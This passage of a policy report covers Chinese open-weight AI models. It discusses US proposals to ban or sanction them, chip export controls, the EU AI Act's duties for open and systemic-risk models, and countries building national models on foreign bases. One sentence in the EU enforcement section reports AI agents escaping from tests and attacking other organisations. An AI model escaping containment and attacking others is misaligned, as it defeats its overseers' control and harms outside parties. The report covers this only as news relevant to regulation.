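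The chairmen found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but that is the largest difference, not a typical one.

On dependence, the chairmen point out that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that newer licences, such as Moonshot's for K3.1 Pro, require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Both facts are public, but Meinhardt and colleagues doubted that the government was the main cause of the open releases.

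The security argument is the weakest part of the case, and Uren's complaint that it is vague seems fair. According to Yeni Şafak, the chairmen did not show that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies.

The chairmen's most concrete security evidence concerns hackers rather than companies like Airbnb. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they cite an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete software attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged that model too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. But five months is close to six, and Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3 was six to seven months. Even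 if the gap had closed completely, stopping American companies from using GLM would not stop criminals from using it.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Congress's intelligence committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than network equipment but usually easier to replace, and the chairmen estimate that replacing one would take months rather than years. A company that has downloaded Kimi can keep using it if relations with China break down, though it would stop getting better versions.

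Five of the chairmen's 12 recommendations bear most directly on open weights:

1. Start a national programme to build American open-weight models.
2. Create a standard for recording where a model came from, along with an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.
3. Ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work.
4. Remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water.
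5. Test Chinese models systematically.

Congress has not enacted any of these. Garbarino and Moolenaar are Republicans and will lose their chairs in January, when Democrats take control of the House. The effort may still continue, since distrust of Chinese technology is common in both parties.

### Why a ban on a file is hard to enforce

Garbarino and Moolenaar did not recommend a ban on all private use. Senator Josh Hawley came closer to one in January 2025, when he introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China. Congress has not passed it.

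Chinese open models can't be stopped at customs like physical goods, because they are files that thousands of people already have. The government could order American websites to delete the Chinese models they host. This would deter casual users, but others could download the same files from a site abroad or get them from a colleague. Blocking known files by their hashes wouldn't work for long either, because anyone could change a file's hash by slightly altering the weights.

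Deciding what counts as a Chinese model is also hard. Suppose an American company downloads Kimi, fine-tunes it on its own data, renames it and sells access through an API. Anyone comparing the two sets of weights would probably find them very similar, because fine-tuning usually changes the numbers only slightly, but customers see only the answers. Anysphere did something like this with Composer 2 and disclosed only after the release that the model was built on Kimi (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*), none of which was illegal.

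The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Many of these have been used to build other models, whose uploaders may not mention, or even know, what the original was. A company could also train an American model on Qwen's answers, and that model would contain none of Qwen's weights but might pick up some of its behavior. A law on Chinese models would have to specify whether it counts as Chinese too. Some of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models raise the same problem because they are Llama models trained on R1's answers. DHS's order covers them because they are DeepSeek products, but it is less clear whether the order covers a model that another company trained on R1's answers.

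A general ban might also face a court challenge. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but it isn't clear whether the same reasoning would cover weights, which people can't read as they can source code.

Government contracts are much easier to police because an agency controls its own computers, can ask a supplier what is inside a product, and can punish a supplier that lies. A bill of materials would help, but only if each company in the supply chain knows and reports what it used.

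The administration is considering a milder measure for everyone else. According to Reuters, the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hope this would discourage companies from using the models without a new ban. The disclosure rule would have the same problem with renamed models, but a company that published a false statement would be taking a legal risk.

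Outside experts mostly oppose a blanket ban on Chinese open models. The Atlantic Council published an argument for regulating conduct instead of code, partly because American start-ups and scientists regularly use open models. An analyst at CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, takes the risks more seriously but also rejects a ban, and wants the government to test Chinese models while directly weakening the companies that make them.

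### Blacklists, sanctions and chips

American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and officials usually refuse to grant one. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but the department had still not published the entry in June 2026, according to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). It had also held off listing more than 100 other companies. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services and of trying to get restricted chips through shell companies. The sources said Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

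Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. By November the administration had still not taken punitive action against Chinese AI developers over their models, according to Reuters. The Commerce Department did add seven Southeast Asian companies to its list on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping restricted chips reach China.

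Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List might not change much. Zhipu has released some of the strongest open models in the world since it was added. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, but they can still download its models. A listing can hurt a developer that needs American chips or software, though Zhipu has found other ways to get computing power.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation. That month, the White House science office said Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA followed in September with an advisory that named six companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The administration had imposed no sanctions by late November. The Pentagon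 had added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June (Holland & Knight, 2026), but that list mainly affects the Pentagon's own contracts and doesn't stop anyone from downloading Qwen.

The chip controls are the most serious measure so far. The November rule on overseas data centres, which has already complicated Moonshot's plans, also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department issued the rule as "interim final", which let it skip the usual public comment period.

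American chip policy has been inconsistent, however. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. Alibaba's share is about 100 times the November rule's licensing threshold. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

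Congress may settle the matter in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Members of both parties want to attach chip controls to it, with support from both parties' House leaders. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Lawmakers were still circulating drafts in early December.

Tighter chip controls could slow the development of future Chinese models, both open and closed, but they don't affect weights that are already public. A chip shortage might encourage open releases, or it might discourage them because a company would have to earn more from each model.

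### Support for American open models

In September 2026 a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies that chose Qwen because it was cheap and worked well would probably want a comparable American model, not just warnings, before they switched.

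American open models include Nvidia's Nemotron, Reflection AI's Beam and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but Uren thinks they aren't as good as the Chinese ones. He calls the chairmen's plan for a national programme a great idea. The programme would give qualified developers public computing power and shared testing facilities, and federal agencies would buy the results. The purchases matter because developers have trouble earning money from weights they give away.

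A public programme could afford the computing needed to train one model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 4 million hours on a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or roughly $8 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The full cost would be many times higher, since a developer also pays for researchers, data and failed experiments. The government has already begun on a smaller scale. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million in money and equipment to the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, to build fully open models for scientists.

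The chairmen also want American open-weight developers to have a lawful way to train on the outputs of the best closed models. They condemn Chinese companies for doing this without permission, so the proposal would need consent from OpenAI and Anthropic or a change in the law. Uren expects both companies' lobbyists to hate it. The proposal would also shorten the capability lag, giving defenders less time to prepare.

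Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the national priority should be *safer* open models. A public programme could pursue this by funding only developers who filter dangerous data out of training and test their models for tamper resistance, which few developers report doing.

### Effects on safety researchers

The DeepSeek orders probably affect few university researchers, because they use Qwen far more often than DeepSeek and the contractor rules don't automatically apply to research grants. But the rules could apply to a university or think tank that does a study for a civilian agency under contract.

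CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro to test it, and presumably needs an exception to test DeepSeek's next model the same way. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reported in 2025 that the need for research exceptions was already complicating attempts in Congress to ban DeepSeek from government. A ban on all Chinese models would need a much broader exception because it would also cover Qwen, the most popular family for this research.

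A ban on private use would do the most damage. American researchers could no longer legally repeat or check the many published experiments on Qwen, while researchers elsewhere could continue. Criminals would ignore the ban, but defenders who follow the law would lose access to models like GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used after it was attacked.

The effect of sanctions is harder to predict. Researchers can still download GLM although its developer, Zhipu, is on the Entity List. Treasury sanctions can be much stricter, since they often forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. A university's lawyers might object to using a sanctioned company's models because it is unclear whether a free download counts as dealing with the company. The Treasury could prevent this by stating that research on published weights is allowed.

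Chip controls do not take away any models researchers already have, but they could reduce and delay new Chinese releases. Limits on American releases would make this worse by making researchers even more dependent on whatever Chinese companies had published.

Disclosure rules could help safety research. If companies had to say which base model their products use, a researcher who found a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would know to look for it in Composer 2. Public funding could help more, particularly if it paid for fully open models, which, unlike Qwen, would give researchers access to their training data.

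## How Europe and other countries treat open weights

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU in the course of business, even as a free download. It applies to developers in Hangzhou or California as much as to Mistral in Paris. The Act lifts some of these duties for open models, but not for those that pose a "systemic risk". Governments elsewhere have mostly faced the more practical question of whether to build on foreign open models or train their own.

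### What the AI Act asks of open models

The table combines the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page with the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

| Duty of the developer | Ordinary open model | Open model with systemic risk |
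|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | Yes |

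The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption in the middle column. Open models help research and innovation, and publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes a model fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on both remain.

The exemption can make it harder for European companies to comply with the act. Suppose a company builds a tool for screening job applicants on a small Qwen model. The company has its own duties under the act, but Alibaba doesn't have to give it the documentation that would help it meet them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July amendment postponed the rules for such tools to December 2027 but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

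A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it without paying. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow this. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to negotiate separate terms. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 probably don't qualify, because their licences require some companies that host them to get a commercial agreement. Kimi K2 probably does, because its licence requires only credit from large users. Developers can still sell optional services, so Alibaba wouldn't lose the exemption by renting servers to people who run Qwen. Developers can also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

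### The 10²⁵ threshold

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models above that threshold get no exemptions for using an open licence. This makes sense because transparency helps outsiders find a model's dangers but doesn't remove them.

By the Epoch AI estimate that ChinaTalk cites, roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the largest Chinese models are over the line. A model would reach that figure with, for example, 100 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

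6 × 100 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

Suppose a Chinese company publishes this model, with 1.5 trillion total parameters, under the MIT licence. Its training compute is twice the EU threshold, so the company must meet every duty in the right-hand column of the table. That compute is only a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations in China's draft export rules, and the model has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, so it would need an export licence only if it ranked among the world's best or had sensitive training data. The thresholds differ partly because the EU uses its threshold to decide who must manage risks, while China would use its own to decide which technology needs permission to leave the country.

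According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, is well under the threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9.7 × 10²⁴, is only 3 percent under, too close to tell which side the model is on. As developers learn to do more with less compute, more models that worry people could keep the exemption. In response, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, or change the threshold.

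The EU also has to find out how much compute a developer used. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims, including those about compute.

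### When a European company fine-tunes a Chinese model

Suppose a German company downloads a Chinese model, fine-tunes it on engineering manuals and sells the result. The Chinese developer, not the website hosting the file, is still responsible for the original model. The German company becomes responsible for the new version only if the fine-tuning significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

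As a rule of thumb, the European Commission asks whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so if the developer trained the original on 10 trillion tokens, the German company would have to train the whole model on more than 3.3 trillion to pass that threshold. A billion tokens of manuals would be about 1/3,300 of that amount. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

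The Commission acknowledges that very few companies will reach this level. A company that does must normally document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties for its version.

The Commission's rule of thumb, a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute, suits companies that want to adapt a model. But it misses the changes that matter most for safety, such as removing a model's refusals, which takes far less compute. The Commission calls the threshold "indicative", so it could still hold someone who removes refusals responsible for significantly changing the model's systemic risk, but it would have more trouble finding someone who uploaded the modified model anonymously.

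Developers outside Europe can also shift responsibility to European companies. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use there, a company that puts the model into a European product anyway becomes the model's provider. That company would have to publish a summary of the training data, which it has probably never seen.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

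The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal can end all use of a hosted model in the EU, but it doesn't affect weights people have already downloaded. Models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

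Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign aren't breaking the law, but they have to prove in some other way that they comply and can expect more questions.

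The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that several Chinese companies, which she didn't name, had received binding requests, Rhein-Zeitung reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She told reporters that by November all the companies asked about safety had replied and the Commission was studying their answers, as Diário de Notícias reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações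 da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

The Commission's next steps have concerned closed models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that on 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, said formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January.

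Open weights make it easier for the Commission to test models. By May, before its powers took effect, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. It could have downloaded and tested any of the leading Chinese models without asking anyone.

### Countries that build on foreign models

The EU can regulate foreign models but, like most countries, it relies on them. Technological dependence means relying on something that people abroad can withhold and that would be slow or expensive to replace. A country that trains no frontier model can depend on others for the model it uses now, better versions later, the chips to run them, and the people who know how to train them.

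The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to the National Law Review. Stanford University's AI Index lists 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones, and no more than eight from any other country.

Singapore now builds its national language model, Sea-Lion, on Alibaba's Qwen3, so the team can concentrate on South-East Asian languages instead of paying for the first and most expensive stage of training. Sea-Lion previously used a different base model, which suggests that such projects can switch when a better one appears.

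Japan has ended up in a similar position, though less openly. In March 2026 the online retailer Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, partly funded by a government programme called Geniac. Homeland Security Newswire reports that people who looked at the model's configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Abeja, another developer with Geniac funding, built its model on Qwen.

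A government that pays for a national model to depend less on foreign technology should know which parts of the model are foreign. Building on a Chinese base isn't in itself dishonest, and the resulting models can still be useful.

### The June 2026 order

Countries that rely on American models learned in June how quickly they could lose access to them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which it had released only days earlier. The order came in an unpublished letter and never appeared in the official record of federal rules.

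The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so at first it shut both models down for everyone, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. A second letter on 26 June allowed some "trusted partners" access. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to a few approved organisations.

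The US government worried that foreign armies and intelligence services would misuse the models. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the G7 summit that month, where French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them. According to Reuters, Chinese officials feared that the United States would use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in Chinese software.

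Customers who had just moved their work to Fable had no warning and no way to know when the model would return. It was gone for only nineteen days, and they could presumably have gone back to an older model in the meantime. A company that had downloaded GLM-5.2 that month would have kept it regardless of what either government did.

### Whether open weights make a country independent

Open weights protect a country well against a sudden cut-off, but less well against a slow one.

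| What a country needs | Hosted foreign model | Downloaded foreign model | Model trained at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current version | Others can switch it off | The country keeps it | The country keeps it |
| A better version next year | Others can withhold it | Others can withhold it | The country has to train it |
| Chips | The foreign company supplies them | Needed to run the model | Needed to run and train it |
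| Knowledge of how to train a model | Little | Some, from papers and experiments | Much more |

The main weakness of relying on another country's open weights is that better versions may stop coming. If China stopped open releases, Rakuten would still have DeepSeek V3, but that model would fall further behind as new ones came out elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that translates official letters well will still do so in three years, but one that defends networks against new kinds of attack might be out of date within months. The risk is also smaller while developers in several countries publish weights, because Beijing could stop new releases of Qwen, Kimi and GLM but not of Mistral's or Meta's models.

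Hardware is a second weakness, and for most countries the supplier to worry about is the United States. Even after compression, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. Since November, sales of advanced chips to Singapore have required an American licence. Singapore could therefore have a Chinese model that nobody can take away and still need Washington's approval to buy the chips to run it. Many smaller countries would run the model on an American cloud service, which could be cut off much as Fable was.

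Expertise is harder to measure. Engineers who fine-tune Qwen learn a lot about data, testing and running large models, but much less about choosing trillions of tokens for the first stage of training or fixing a run that goes wrong, because developers rarely publish those details.

Open weights therefore give a country time, but not full independence. If a foreign supplier stops supplying models, a country that has already downloaded the weights and has somewhere to run them can keep using them while it looks for a replacement.

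### Training a model at home

South Korea reportedly removed the internet company Naver from its national programme because Naver's model relied on pre-trained components that it hadn't developed independently. That standard is much stricter than Singapore's or Japan's. It forces Korean companies to learn the whole process of building a model, but it also excludes a capable company and may produce weaker models at first.

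Other national projects depend more on foreign models than they appear to. More than a third of those that use an open model as a base use an American one. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and computing power, yet its K2 Think reasoning model is based on Qwen.

Mistral is the European company closest to the frontier. National Law Review calls the company's flagship a strong open-weight model but not a frontier one. Europe therefore has a good model that neither Beijing nor Washington can withdraw, though it performs less well than frontier models.

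Computing time for a single model isn't the main obstacle for a rich country. On the assumptions that put Kimi K2.5's training run at about $8 million, a run like GPT-5's would cost about $90 million and occupy some 21,000 chips for three months. Staff, data and failed experiments would add much more to the cost, and the country would have to pay all of this again for the next model.

Switzerland's Apertus shows that a model's capability depends on much more than the amount of computation used to train it. Its developers trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model, took roughly the same amount. Apertus came out earlier, and its developers used only data they could openly account for, which explains part of the gap. But Moonshot, Kimi's developer, also clearly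 got more capability from each operation. The advantage of Apertus is that Swiss researchers can study and repeat the whole training process.

The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI through a programme called InvestAI. The Decoder reports that the programme's planned data centres are behind schedule and that its budget is small compared with what American technology companies spend. The data centres would run mostly on Nvidia's chips, as nearly all such projects do.

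The American export controls on closed weights, issued in January 2025, cover even models trained abroad if they were trained on American chips. The Trump administration doesn't enforce these controls but never removed them from the regulations, so it could enforce them without notice. They exempt published weights, which gives foreign developers an unusual reason to release their models.

For most countries, the cheapest protection is to keep copies of good open models from several developers, keep enough hardware to run them, and practise switching. Training a smaller model domestically also makes sense if a country wants the expertise or needs a language that foreign developers neglect. Trying to match the frontier makes sense only for countries that can keep paying for it.

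### What international bodies recommend

International bodies have given governments little specific advice about open weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, reviews the evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments. It recognises that open weights help researchers and people with fewer resources, but warns that released weights are hard to control and that their misuse is harder to trace.

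The United Nations has been more supportive of open models. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, its members committed to developing and sharing "safe and secure" open-source software and open AI models by 2030, but they didn't define what would make an open model safe.

More recent proposals are mostly about powerful AI in general. The EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk. The open letter to European leaders supports the Canadian plan and asks the Commission to use all its powers, from testing models to removing them from the market, if developers' answers aren't good enough.

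These measures would work best on hosted models, because a developer can't report an incident that happens on someone else's computer. For open weights, governments would need to do more of the testing before release and collect incident reports from developers and from the companies that host and use the models.
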